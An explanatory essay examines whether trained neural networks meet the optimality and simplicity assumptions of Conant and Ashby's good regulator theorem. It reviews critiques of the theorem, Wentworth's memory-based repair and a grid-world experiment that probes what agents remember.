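# Do trained neural networks meet the assumptions of the good regulator theorem?

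## The good regulator theorem, its proof and its two assumptions

The good regulator theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Roger Conant, an information engineer, and W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, published it in 1970 in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, a paper whose title is the theorem's conclusion. A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances, such as an airport control tower or the part of a brain that holds body temperature constant. Engineers of the time often built a model of a system before trying to control it, but they regarded this as one option among several. Conant and Ashby set out to prove that a model is necessary. They hoped the proof would reassure designers that modelling was worth the effort and help neurophysiologists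 understand what a brain has to do.

James Crutchfield wrote a modern commentary on the paper, *Requisite Complexity*, for an anthology of foundational papers in complexity science, and Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, trace the paper's influence through control theory into present-day cognitive science. If good control requires a model, then a neural network that controls something well must have acquired a model of it during training, although no programmer put one there. This inference depends on the theorem's two main assumptions, that the regulator is optimal and that it is the simplest of the optimal ones.

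It is not obvious that a trained network is either optimal or simple. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. The designers choose a loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are bad. A program computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over many batches of examples. This procedure, called gradient descent, has no general guarantee of reaching the lowest possible loss. The usual loss also measures how well the network performs, with little or no penalty for complexity.

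### Regulation, entropy and information

Conant and Ashby illustrate regulation with a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The disturbances are variations in the bird's angle of approach, the wind, the light and the hunter's stance. The hunter's brain is the regulator, and it regulates well if the shot hits the bird whatever the disturbances are.

One can score such a regulator by whether every outcome falls within a set of good outcomes or, if outcomes are numerical, by whether the typical error is small. Conant and Ashby preferred entropy because it also works when outcomes can only be sorted into kinds, such as the species of fish caught in a trawl.

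Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Shannon introduced it in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). For an outcome Z with possible values z, the formula is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where the sum runs over all the values and the unit is the bit. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin has 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits. The proof of the theorem uses one property of this formula. If some probability moves from a less likely outcome to a more likely one, entropy falls. A coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits, and one that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47.

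Low entropy means the outcome is predictable, but not necessarily desirable. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) uses Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that holds a room at 350°F with near certainty. Its outcome entropy is close to zero, so it is an excellent regulator by Conant and Ashby's measure.

Two more quantities describe how a regulator's action R depends on the state S of the thing it controls. The conditional probability p(R|S) is the probability of each action given each state. From it follows the conditional entropy H(R|S), the uncertainty about the action that remains, on average, for someone who already knows the state. If the state settles the action completely, H(R|S) is zero. The mutual information between the two,

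I(R;S) = H(R) − H(R|S),

is the amount by which knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the action. It is symmetric, so it is also the amount by which seeing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. Rearranged, the formula splits the variety in a regulator's behaviour into two parts, H(R) = I(R;S) + H(R|S): a part that tracks the system and a part that is noise.

### The setup and an example

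Conant and Ashby take as given the set of possible states S, their probabilities p(S), the set of possible actions R, and a rule ψ that fixes the outcome, Z = ψ(R, S). Only the regulator can vary, and they describe it entirely by its conditional probabilities p(R|S). Together with p(S) and ψ, these determine how often each outcome occurs, and therefore the entropy H(Z). A regulator is optimal if no other choice of p(R|S) gives a lower H(Z).

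In these terms, the theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator produces actions related to the states by a mapping h from S to R, which assigns exactly one action to each state.

For example, let S take the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 with equal probability, and let the actions be the whole numbers from 1 to 8. An action matches the state if it equals S or S + 4, so state 3 has two matching actions, 3 and 7. The outcome Z is 0 if the action matches the state and S if it doesn't.

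If the regulator never matches the state, Z is a copy of S and has 2 bits of entropy, whereas a regulator that always matches keeps Z at 0, with no entropy. Ignoring the state doesn't reduce the entropy below 2 bits. A regulator that always takes action 1 matches only in state 1, so the outcomes are 0, 2, 3 and 4 with equal probability, which is again 2 bits. Picking at random among the eight actions is worse, at 2.31 bits, because the occasional match adds 0 as a fifth possible outcome.

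### The proof

The main step in the proof is a lemma stating that, under an optimal regulator, each state leads to a single outcome. Suppose instead that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action r₁, with outcome z₁, and sometimes an action r₂, with a different outcome z₂. Shifting a little probability in that state from one action to the other raises the total probability of one outcome and lowers that of the other by the same amount, while the probabilities of all other outcomes stay the same. If the shift is towards whichever of the two outcomes is already more common over all states (or towards either, if they are equally common), the two probabilities move further apart and entropy falls. This contradicts the assumption that the regulator already achieved the lowest possible entropy.

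In the example, suppose the regulator matches in states 1, 2 and 3, but in state 4 tosses a fair coin to choose between action 4, which matches, and action 1, which misses. The outcome is then 0 with probability 7/8 and 4 with probability 1/8, so its entropy is 0.54 bits. Biasing the coin towards action 4 makes outcome 0 more likely, and the entropy falls steadily until it reaches zero, when the regulator always chooses action 4.

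The lemma establishes that Z is a function of S, but the theorem concerns R. R need not be a function of S, because several actions may lead to the same outcome in the same state, and an optimal regulator can choose among them at random. Conant and Ashby remove this randomness. For each state, they pick any one of the actions that the regulator might take, give it probability one and give the rest probability zero. The outcome is the same whichever action they pick, so H(Z) does not change. Every entry in p(R|S) is now one or zero, with a single one for each state, so p(R|S) defines a mapping from S to R. They write that this regulator is "in an obvious sense" the simplest.

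Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, makes the last step of the proof more exact by restating the theorem with the conditional entropy H(R|S) in place of the word "simplest". In this version, the optimal regulators with the lowest H(R|S) are functions of the state. "Simplest" in the original theorem therefore means only that the regulator has no needless randomness.

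### What each assumption contributes

The matching example shows the separate effect of each assumption. The table gives, in bits, the entropy of the outcome, H(Z); the noise in the action, H(R|S); and the information that the action carries about the state, I(R;S).

| Regulator | Outcome entropy | Noise in the action | Information about S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes action 1 every time | 2 | 0 | 0 |
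| Picks at random among all eight actions | 2.31 | 3 | 0 |
| Takes action S + 1, or 1 when S is 4 (never matches) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Tosses a coin between S and S + 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Takes action S | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The coin-tossing regulator is optimal because both of its actions match. It is not a function of S, since state 3 sometimes produces action 3 and sometimes action 7, so by Conant and Ashby's criterion it is not a model of the system. But anyone who sees its action can work out the state exactly by subtracting 4 from any number above 4. The action carries the full 2 bits about S, as it does in the last row. Replacing the coin with a fixed choice removes one bit of noise without adding any information about the system.

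In this task, the regulator must have information about S only because it is optimal and no action matches two different states. The action of a regulator that matches every time therefore determines the state. If one action worked for every state, an optimal regulator would not need any information about S.

The regulator in the third row responds deterministically to the state, so a mapping from S to R describes it perfectly, yet it misses every time. Being a function of the system's state is therefore no evidence of good regulation. The theorem shows that a successful and simple regulator is such a function, but not the converse.

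In the example, success alone guarantees that the regulator carries information about the system. Showing that it carries no other information requires some form of minimality. Conant and Ashby's form is weak for this purpose, because it rules out randomness but allows the regulator's action to depend needlessly on the state. If every action in the example instead gave outcome 0 in every state, the regulator that takes action S would still be optimal and free of randomness. It would therefore still count as one of the simplest, although its 2 bits of information about S would serve no purpose. A later version of the theorem, for regulators with a memory, requires instead that the regulator store as little information as possible. In other writing about neural networks, simplicity usually means that the function the network computes has a short description. A network could meet one of these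 requirements without meeting another.

### The side assumptions

The proof also depends on some less noticed conditions, including Conant and Ashby's assumption that all optimal regulators produce the same outcome probabilities. The assumption would fail if the example had a ninth action that gave the outcome 9 in every state. A regulator that always matches and one that always takes action 9 would then both have zero entropy, but Z would always be 0 for the first and 9 for the second. Conant and Ashby set such ties aside, saying they would complicate the proof without changing anything essential.

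They seem to have been right about this. Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) gives a proof that doesn't need the assumption. If a regulator randomises between two actions at one observation, and its behaviour everywhere else is held fixed, the overall outcome probabilities are a mixture of those from always taking the first action there and those from always taking the second. A mixture of two different distributions has more entropy than the weighted average of their entropies, so at least one of the two unmixed policies gives lower entropy than the mixture, even if the two tie with each other. In the example, tossing a coin each time to choose between a match and action 9 yields one bit of entropy, while always making the same choice yields none.

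The assumption that the regulator responds to S itself matters more. It is implicit in the notation. Choosing p(R|S) freely assumes that the regulator can act differently in every state, so it must be able to tell the states apart. In Harwood's example of a case outside the theorem, the system's state is a string of ten bits and the regulator sees only the first five.

The proof doesn't mention the regulator's inputs. Conant and Ashby considered this a strength because it lets the proof apply to more than one arrangement of the parts. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, argues that the omission replaces the original problem with an easier one. Wentworth's view is stronger, because the free choice of p(R|S) includes policies that a regulator with partial information could never carry out.

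The repair is short in the simplest case, where the regulator receives an observation X that determines S exactly but may also include irrelevant detail. The same proof then gives a stronger conclusion, that the simplest optimal regulator's action depends on X only through S. If X in the matching example consists of the state and a colour, red or blue with equal probability, that has no effect on the outcome, a regulator could take action S on red and S + 4 on blue. Its action is fully determined by X, but given S alone, each of the two actions has probability one half. This regulator is therefore not minimal, for the same reason as the coin-tossing regulator. Similarly, a neural network that computes a fixed function of its input has no randomness of its own, but it can still contain what counts as noise under the theorem if its outputs vary with details of the input that are irrelevant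 to the task. When X leaves the state uncertain, the original theorem no longer applies, and later versions replace S with the posterior, the probabilities of the possible states given X.

Conant and Ashby distinguish regulation by error, which many everyday control systems use, from regulation by cause. In their example, a cow regulates by error when its blood cools and a centre in its brain then makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. It regulates by cause when sensors in its skin detect the cold air, so it can begin to respond before its blood temperature falls. Regulation by error can never reduce the entropy of the outcome to zero, because some error must occur before the regulator can act. The rest of their paper concerns regulation by cause, though they thought much of it also applied to regulation by error.

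A room thermostat senses the temperature, which is the outcome Z. In the comments on Harwood's explainer, Richard Kennaway argues that the theorem therefore doesn't cover the thermostat or any other control system that senses the variable it controls. Harwood replies that one can unroll the loop into time steps, with the temperature at each step feeding into the next decision. That may make the thermostat fit the theorem's diagram, but the theorem's single choice of an action in a known state is still much simpler than most of what engineers mean by control.

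The last of these conditions is that p(S) stays constant, but Conant and Ashby allowed for slow drift. The theorem then holds over any period in which the probabilities are nearly constant, and the best mapping changes as they do.

### From a mapping to a model

The paper's title refers to "every good regulator". The abstract limits the claim to regulators that are "maximally both successful and simple", but makes a stronger claim about them, that they must be isomorphic with the system. An isomorphism is a one-to-one correspondence that preserves structure, so either side can be reconstructed from the other. The theorem establishes only a mapping from S to R, which can merge any number of states into a single action. In the example with nine actions, the regulator that always takes action 9 satisfies the theorem because its action is a constant function of S, yet observing that action reveals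 nothing about the state.

Conant and Ashby knew that much depended on how they defined "model". They considered cases ranging from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map on which only the connections are right, and found no natural boundary between models and everything else. They admitted that adjusting the definitions might secure "practically any assertion one likes", including the paper's title. In the definition they chose, the regulator's actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping h". For the case where the regulator and system share the same input, Conant and Ashby made the stronger claim that R must be "a homo- or isomorphism" of S. A homomorphism again allows states to merge.

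Conant and Ashby also qualified the word "every". Their first comment on the theorem is that it allows for regulators that are just as successful as the simplest ones but are not models. They write that, among optimal regulators, "the ones which are not [models] are all unnecessarily complex". The coin-tosser in the matching example is one of these. As Thobani observes, the proof shows that if a system has any good regulator, it has one that is a function of the system's state, not that every good regulator is such a function. By the end of the paper, Conant and Ashby mention the qualification only in a parenthesis, and they declare that there can no longer be any question about whether the brain models its environment, because "it must".

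The proof also does not address how a regulator works internally. It describes a regulator only by p(R|S), the probability of each action given each state, so the theorem treats two networks that act alike as the same regulator even if their internal workings are entirely different. Harwood calls the result behavioural for this reason, and adds that it concerns optimal behaviour and leaves open how a system might learn it.

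Later citations tend to drop most of these limits and change "be a model" to "contain a model". *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) disputes that the theorem has anything to do with consciousness but fully accepts that regulation requires an internal model, giving the thermostat as an example. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) takes the theorem to mean that nothing can control its surroundings adaptively unless it has a model of them or is one itself, but then distinguishes a model that an observer uses to describe an organism's behaviour from one that is part of the organism's internal organisation. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), which considers the theorem's premises with neural networks in mind, sets the theorem aside because it depends on conditions "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings".

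## The view that the theorem tells us nothing about trained networks

Some critics accept Conant and Ashby's proof but think the result is too weak to support any conclusion about a neural network, even one that meets all the theorem's conditions. Others found it hard to tell what the result was. In a 2016 blog post, *The Internal Model Principle*, the mathematical physicist John Baez complained that Conant and Ashby never clearly state their hypotheses and conclusion, and guessed at the core of the theorem instead. Wentworth worked through the proof and thought the paper might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen".

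Wentworth objects to the theorem's use of the word "model". People usually make a model by reconstructing a system's variables or structure from limited information. Conant and Ashby's regulator only has to be a function of the system's state, a notion of model that Wentworth calls "rather silly". Even if the system were extremely complex, an identity function, which returns its input unchanged, would qualify. In the matching example, where an action succeeds if it equals S or S + 4, the identity function is one of the best regulators available. A wire carrying the state from input to output could implement it without reconstructing anything, because the regulator receives the full state as input.

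### A model or a policy

The word "model" has a more demanding meaning in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for good results. A model-based agent has a component that predicts what will happen next for any state and action, so it can compare actions before taking one. A model-free agent learns only a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. Erdogan (2021), working from Daniel Scholten's primer on the theorem rather than the original paper, points out in *Good Regulator Theorem* that Conant and Ashby's p(R|S) is a policy. Model-free agents therefore count as having models in the theorem's sense, and the theorem has no bearing on whether a good agent needs to predict anything.

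A model in the reinforcement learning sense would include the fact that action 5 in state 3 misses and gives outcome 3. The regulator that takes action 3 in state 3 can match every time without containing that fact in any form.

*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a post that treats such results as simple corollaries, goes further. It argues that an agent choosing between policies needs to know only how much utility (a number for how good an outcome is) to expect from each. The agent could calculate this from a detailed model of the environment, but it could also do without one. A reply under the post, evidently by Wentworth, totally endorses this view of the original theorem and "at least somewhat" endorses it for Wentworth's own repaired version.

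### Low entropy and bad outcomes

A different objection concerns what Conant and Ashby meant by "good". In the comments on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, one reader imagines streets that tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that tries to keep them clean will sometimes fail because of events it can't foresee, but if it does nothing, the streets are reliably full. Suppose that trying keeps them clean nine days in ten. The outcome then has 0.47 bits of entropy, compared with zero for doing nothing. By Conant and Ashby's measure, the idle regulator is better, and because it does the same thing every time, it is also a "model" of the system.

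Another commenter replied that "good" here means good at keeping the outcome regular. This was Conant and Ashby's stated definition, and they never claimed that it made the outcome desirable. The first commenter still thought Conant and Ashby should have justified the definition. Thobani reports a possible justification from a reviewer, who suggested they may have believed that confining the outcome to a narrow range was the hard part, and that where the range should lie was a matter of choice.

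Wentworth argued in defence that Z can be defined so that higher utility means lower entropy. If a utility has an upper limit, subtracting a large enough constant makes it always negative. Z can then be a string of coin tosses with as many bits of entropy as the utility is below zero. A utility of −2 gives two fair tosses, and a biased coin can supply any fraction of a bit. Worse results produce more randomness, so a regulator lowers the entropy by avoiding them.

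A further comment showed that this construction needs a correction, because the entropy of Z also includes uncertainty about which utility the regulator will get. A regulator that always gets −2 produces two tosses and 2 bits. A regulator that gets −1 half the time and −2 the other half never does worse and does better half the time, but its string has 2.5 bits of entropy, 1.5 from the tosses and 1 from the uncertain length. The correction makes the number of tosses depend on each result's probability as well as its utility. But the regulator's policy determines those probabilities, so the rule that produces Z now changes with the policy. Conant and Ashby's proof assumes a fixed, deterministic rule, so it doesn't apply to this construction.

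Scoring outcomes by utility from the start, as Wentworth's post does, is simpler. Neural network training already uses such a score, the loss. A designer who wanted clean streets would choose a loss that is high when the streets are dirty, and gradient descent would then push the network away from the idle policy. The garbage objection is a good objection to Conant and Ashby's definition, but it does little to weaken the idea that successful networks need models.

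### Success without information

The constant regulator is a more serious problem. A regulator that tracks the state did as well as the one that always takes action 9, but some tasks have no such alternative. Let S again be uniform on 1 to 4, and let Z be 0 if R is 0 and S otherwise. Always taking action 0 gives an outcome entropy of zero, and no other regulator achieves this, because a different action in only some states would add a second possible outcome, and a different action in every state would make Z a copy of S. The only regulator that can count as a model of this system under the theorem therefore has no information about S, and a network could learn the task by ignoring its input.

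Erdogan's version is a regulator that always closes its eyes, which guarantees the same final state whatever the initial one. Erdogan would rule this out by requiring the regulator to reach a specified goal state as often as possible. That excludes useless actions of this kind, but not constant regulators. In Thobani's example, a golfer must choose the angle of a putter, and the ground slopes so that the ball always ends up in the hole. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then a perfect regulator that achieves the right goal, but its angle doesn't model where the hole is.

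One way to exclude such cases is to require that different states of the system always correspond to different states of the regulator. One version of the internal model principle, a family of results in control theory, includes this requirement. Thobani argues that this requirement is still too permissive, using the example of a bicycle's suspension spring. Each height of the terrain under the wheel compresses the spring to a different length, so the height can be determined exactly from the length. But the spring is only pushed by the terrain. It makes no predictions about the terrain and couldn't be used to simulate the ground ahead. Thobani concludes that a genuine model must make predictions that an agent can use. Similarly, a network's activity may correspond perfectly to the state of the environment and still be only a trace of the current input.

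### When minimality is automatic and when it isn't

A network that receives the state S and computes a fixed function of it automatically meets the theorem's minimality requirement, even before training, when its weights are random, or after training fails. The theorem's conclusion holds trivially for every such network, so it can't be evidence that training put a model in the network.

The conclusion has more content when the input is an observation X that includes irrelevant detail, as with the regulator that takes action S on red and S + 4 on blue. There are eight inputs (four states in two colours), each with two matching actions, so 2⁸ = 256 functions match every time. Only 2⁴ = 16 of them ignore colour, and the other 240 depend on it needlessly, as this regulator does. With a second irrelevant two-valued detail, 65,536 functions match every time, and still only 16 ignore both details.

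All these functions have the same loss if the loss measures only whether the action matches. The theorem gives no reason to expect gradient descent to find one of the 16. Training doesn't choose functions at random and may well favour simple ones, so we can't conclude that a trained network has one chance in 16 of being minimal. But any such preference would come from the network and its training, and one would have to establish it separately.

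### Imperfect knowledge of the state

In most practical tasks, the observation doesn't determine the state. Wentworth extended the theorem to this case for regulators that maximise expected utility. Such a regulator chooses separately for each observation, picking an action with the highest expected utility given the posterior. Two observations with the same posterior have the same optimal actions, so the regulator doesn't need to respond to them differently. The simplest optimal regulator is therefore a function of the posterior.

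Wentworth wasn't sure whether this was also true for entropy, because the best action for one observation can then depend on what the regulator does for others. Suppose there are two equally likely observations, and the first always leads to outcome 1. For the second, the regulator can either guarantee outcome 2 or take a gamble that leads to outcome 1 with 90% probability and outcome 3 otherwise. The guarantee looks better for that observation alone because it leaves no uncertainty. But across both observations, the guarantee makes outcomes 1 and 2 equally likely, which gives 1 bit of entropy, while the gamble makes outcome 1 happen 95% of the time, which gives only 0.29 bits.

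In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), Harwood proved that a regulator with the lowest possible entropy and no needless complexity takes the same action for any two observations with the same posterior. The proof holds even if the state and action don't fully determine the outcome.

In the matching example, suppose X reveals only the irrelevant colour and whether S is in the lower pair (1 and 2) or the upper pair (3 and 4). A regulator does best by choosing one state in each pair and always matching it, which leaves 1.5 bits of entropy. If it takes action 3 for the upper pair, it could take action 1 on red and action 5 on blue for the lower pair. Both match state 1, so the entropy stays at 1.5 bits and the dependence on colour is merely unnecessary. If it takes action 2 on blue instead, it matches just as often, but its misses in the lower pair now produce two different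 outcomes and the entropy rises to 1.75 bits.

Minimising entropy is enough here to rule out one kind of dependence on irrelevant detail. Neural networks are usually trained on losses that average over separate examples, and such a loss, if it counted misses, would be the same for all three regulators. Training therefore does less to stop a network depending on the colour than minimising entropy does for Harwood's regulator.

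Harwood is modest about what the result means. In some setups, a good regulator gives the same output for every observation, and a constant output still counts as a function of the posterior. Like the original, the theorem is only about behaviour, so a lookup table from observations to actions could satisfy it without calculating any posterior.

### Falling short of the optimum

Both the original theorem and the 2025 version require the regulator to reach the exact minimum of entropy. In the original matching example, a regulator might succeed 95% of the time in every state. Its outcome is then 0 with probability 0.95 and each of the other four values with probability 0.0125, so the entropy is about 0.39 bits. That is far better than the 2 bits of a regulator that ignores the state, but the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem still doesn't apply if the success rate rises to 99.9%, where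 the entropy is about 0.013 bits. The proof shows that an imperfect regulator could be better, which gives no information about what that regulator is like.

Some networks cannot be exactly optimal because of how their actions are chosen. Many networks give a probability for each action, and a program then draws one at random. The usual formula for these probabilities never gives exactly zero, so in the matching example there is always some chance of a miss. If the program instead picks the most probable action, the network can be exactly optimal, but training is not guaranteed to make it so. Other theorems use different arguments to give bounds for regulators that succeed only most of the time.

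### The request for a practical example

In the comments on Harwood's generalisation, a critic asked for one practical system that the original theorem describes. The critic was thinking of control systems such as thermostats, and objected that the theorem's setup doesn't include time, that the regulator can't sense the outcome, and that low entropy doesn't specify which outcome to aim for. Harwood answered that the theorem concerns a toy model and that no practical example would satisfy all these complaints. Harwood was interested in the theory of agents, where reducing entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal, though not sufficient. A thermostat could average 25°C while the temperature ranged evenly from −25°C to 75°C, but a better one would keep it in a narrow band around 25°C. The critic called the theorem "pretty useless, period" and replied that the narrow band could just as well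 be around the wrong temperature.

Readers of Harwood's earlier explainer had proposed examples of machines that don't measure their outcomes, including a dishwasher and a robot that estimates its position from the turning of its wheels. Richard Kennaway objected that the robot controls only its estimate, which can drift away from its real position. He added that a controller heating a house without measuring the indoor temperature would need information on how well the walls conduct heat, how powerful the heater is and how many people are in the room, and would save only the cost of a thermometer. The dishwasher fits the theorem better, but if it runs the same cycle whatever is inside, it is another constant regulator.

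Some neural networks resemble the theorem's setup more closely than a thermostat does, although the critics are right about most control engineering. An image classifier receives a picture X, gives a label R and stops, with no feedback from the outcome. S is the object in the picture, and Z could record whether the label is right or wrong. With this Z, however, the entropy is zero whether the classifier is always right or always wrong. Scoring by utility instead of entropy fixes this, and the theorem then implies that a perfect classifier without needless variation gives the same label to pictures that produce the same posterior over S. This constrains the classifier only weakly, because one that only has to tell cats from dogs can ignore almost everything else in the picture. To strengthen the constraint, Wentworth makes the task more demanding, so that a regulator must store information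 before it knows which decision it will face.

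## The view that limited memory and many tasks repair the theorem

Wentworth's repaired theorem, in the last part of *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, concerns a regulator that has to remember. It first receives an observation X and stores a memory M, which depends only on X. Later it receives Y, which determines its task, and it chooses its action R using only M and Y. The outcome Z depends on the action, the task and the system's state S, and a utility function scores the outcome. A hospital shift change works roughly like this. The day doctor examines a patient and writes notes, and the night doctor has to use them to answer whatever question comes up.

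The theorem has four conditions. The regulator plays optimally, meaning it gets the highest possible expected utility. Information arrives in stages, so the regulator has to keep some of it until it acts. M holds as little information as optimal play allows. Y can specify enough different tasks that, for any two observations that lead to different posteriors over S, the best action differs on at least one task. Under these conditions, M corresponds one-to-one with the posterior, so two observations leave the same memory exactly when they lead to the same posterior.

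Wentworth's formulas also treat Y as independent of X and S. Any task can therefore follow any observation, and learning the task gives the regulator no further information about the state.

### An example with four observations

Let S be 0 or 1, and let X take the values a, b, c and d with equal probability. One possible task is to guess S, with 1 point for a correct guess. The other is to accept or decline a bet that wins 1 point if S is 1 and loses 3 points if S is 0. If p is the probability that S is 1, the bet gains p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points on average, so it is worth taking only if p is above 0.75.

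| Observation | Probability that S = 1 | Best guess | Take the bet? | Smallest memory for both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | No | Low |
| b | 0.2 | 0 | No | Low |
| c | 0.6 | 1 | No | Middle |
| d | 0.9 | 1 | Yes | High |

If guessing is the only task, the regulator needs to store only which guess to make. This takes 1 bit, and the regulator is right 77.5% of the time. Storing more wouldn't improve its score. The bit is the same for posteriors of 0.6 and 0.9, so it is not a copy of the posterior.

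Once the bet is added, a regulator that still treats c and d alike can only act on their average probability, which is exactly 0.75, so it gains nothing on average from the bet. A regulator that tells them apart takes the bet only after d and gains an average of 0.6 points per bet taken, or 0.15 points per bet offered. An optimal regulator therefore needs three memory states, whose probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 give an entropy of 1.5 bits.

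A regulator could also store X itself. That takes 2 bits and earns exactly the same score. The extra half bit records whether the observation was a or b, which is irrelevant to S. For any memory that determines the posterior P,

H(M) = H(P) + H(M|P),

which in this case is 2 = 1.5 + 0.5. The two tasks together force M to include the 1.5 bits. Only minimality removes the other half bit.

### The proof

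Wentworth first assumes there is exactly one optimal strategy, meaning one best response to each combination of observation and task. Two observations that lead to the same posterior then have the same best response to each task, as in Wentworth's version without memory.

If two observations give different posteriors, the rich set of tasks includes one on which the best actions differ. M is the regulator's only record of which observation it received, so the two observations must produce different values of M. M therefore determines the posterior.

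We still have to show that M contains nothing else. Suppose two observations lead to the same posterior but leave different memories. The regulator could store the same memory for both and follow the same strategy after either, without losing utility. This would lower the entropy of M, so the original memory was not minimal.

In the proof, optimal play and a rich set of tasks force M to contain the posterior, and minimality only rules out M containing anything more. Someone who wants to argue that a neural network has a model of its environment needs only the first result, so a network that also remembers a lot of irrelevant detail would not be a counterexample.

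The richness condition can require many tasks, though. When S has only two values, a task with two actions has at most one probability at which the better action changes, so separating k different posteriors takes at least k − 1 such tasks. If the example had a fifth observation with a posterior probability of 0.7, the best action would be the same as for c in both the guess and the bet, and the smallest memory would merge the two observations unless a third task separated them.

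For any two different posteriors, there is a task that requires different actions under each. One posterior must give some state a higher probability than the other does, so a bet on that state with a break-even point between the two probabilities is worth taking under one posterior but not the other. *Natural Abstraction* (2023), a post by paulom, includes a more general proof that for any two different posteriors, some utility function separates them. But the tasks an agent actually faces may not include enough of these.

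### Containment without minimality or a unique optimum

Wentworth says that the assumption of a unique optimal strategy mainly simplifies the proof and that the conclusion holds without it. This is true only if "different best actions" means having no best action in common. Suppose a regulator has to guess which of three boxes holds a prize, and each of three equally likely observations rules out one box, leaving the other two equally likely. When the observation rules out box 1, the best choices are boxes 2 and 3. When it rules out box 2, they are boxes 1 and 3. These sets differ, but the regulator can merge the two observations and always pick box 3 without doing worse, since it can't be right more than half the time anyway.

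The three posteriors in this example need only two memory states, which take 0.92 bits instead of the 1.58 needed to keep all three distinct. Minimality makes containment harder to achieve here, because the regulator saves memory by discarding part of the posterior. Adding bets on the individual boxes would prevent that loss.

Such cases can't arise if, for any two different posteriors, some task has no action that is optimal for both. Containment then follows without assuming minimality or a unique optimum. Suppose that two observations with different posteriors left the same memory. On a task with no action optimal for both, the regulator would choose its action in the same way after either observation. To be optimal in both cases, it could use only actions that are optimal under both posteriors, and there are none. An optimal regulator must therefore store different memories for the two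 observations. This holds even if M includes any amount of other information and the regulator chooses at random among equally good actions.

The example with the bet meets this condition because guessing separates 0.2 from 0.6 and 0.9, the bet separates 0.6 from 0.9, and there are no ties.

But without minimality, a regulator that stores X word for word also "contains" the posterior, since anyone who knows X and the probabilities can calculate it. For example, the night doctor could have a video of the examination instead of notes. Such a regulator may do all its interpretation after Y arrives, and only as much as the task requires. Minimality rules this out because it requires the regulator to have discarded everything irrelevant to S by the time it stores M. Containment alone establishes only that the information is there in some form, which may be a weaker claim than people have in mind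 when they say that an agent has a model.

### A test with trained networks

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that are only nearly optimal. The agent acts over many time steps in one of several possible environments, which differ in how actions change the state. It has to work out from experience which environment it is in. It also receives a goal, and its actions depend only on that goal and its memory.

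Suppose that, for some goal, nearly optimal agents in two environments pass through the same state, but the good actions there are entirely different. Every good action is better than every other action by at least some fixed gap. Then the memories that the agent has on reaching that state must differ between the environments. Yamin and colleagues measure the difference by total variation distance, which is 0 if two probability distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The distance is at least

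1 − η₁ − η₂, where η = ε / (ρ γᵗ g)

for each environment. Here ε is the most utility by which the agent falls short of the optimum, ρ is a lower bound on the probability of reaching the shared state, γᵗ is the discount on rewards that come t steps later, and g is the gap. If the agent always reaches the state and the discount is negligible, an agent that falls short by a tenth of the gap can take bad actions there at most a tenth of the time. Its memories in the two environments must then be at least 0.8 apart.

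The theorem requires the sets of good actions for different environments to be disjoint, but it doesn't assume minimality or that the agent calculates posteriors. Yamin and colleagues point out that an agent doesn't have to distinguish two different environments if one action works well in both.

They tested the idea in a small grid where a corridor leads to a fork, with one arm going up and the other down. The goal is to reach the end of a specified arm. The up and down controls work normally in one version of the grid and are swapped in the other. They trained several kinds of network by reinforcement learning, with eight runs of each. A network without memory reached the correct end only 19% of the time, although always taking the same arm would have given 50%. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to contradictory training signals, which often left the network at the fork without settling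 on an arm. Networks with some form of memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. A network without memory that was given the version as an input always succeeded.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict which version the agent was in from the network's internal activity at the fork. On the first visit, the classifier couldn't tell the versions apart for any network, because nothing in the corridor reveals the version. After the agent had tried an arm and come back, the classifier was right 97% to 100% of the time for the networks with memory, but only 50% of the time, the same as chance, for the network without memory.

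This illustrates the reasoning better than it tests the exact theorem. The theorem compares the agent with the best possible agent for each version, which goes the right way at once and so visits the fork only once. An agent that has to discover the version can't have different memories in the two versions on its first visit, so it can't perform close enough to the best agent for the theorem to apply. On the return visit, the simpler argument for containment is enough. The position and goal are the same in both versions but the right moves are opposite, so a network that moves correctly in both must have stored something that distinguishes them.

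The experiment doesn't measure what else the networks stored, so it provides no evidence about minimality. The most successful network that had to discover the version received an exact record of its recent positions and moves, which is much like storing X. It did slightly better than the networks that had to learn what to remember.

Distinguishing two versions of an environment also takes much less information than predicting what each action will do. Yamin and colleagues address prediction with a second theorem, which adds goals designed so that the value of an action depends on the probabilities of the next state. If an agent's memory is enough to estimate all these values accurately, one can approximately reconstruct those probabilities from it, at least as far as the added goals can test them. But the theorem assumes that the memory is sufficient rather than deriving this from the agent's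 success. In the grid, a second network was trained to predict the next position from the agent's memory and action. At the fork, its predictions were wrong 17% of the time for one of the networks with memory, compared with 46% for always predicting the most common next position. For the network without memory, both error rates were 28%.

### What the memory reveals by itself

Wentworth concludes that M "definitely has to store exactly the posterior". *Natural Abstraction* disputes this. The theorem shows that memories and posteriors correspond one-to-one, but the memories can be arbitrary labels.

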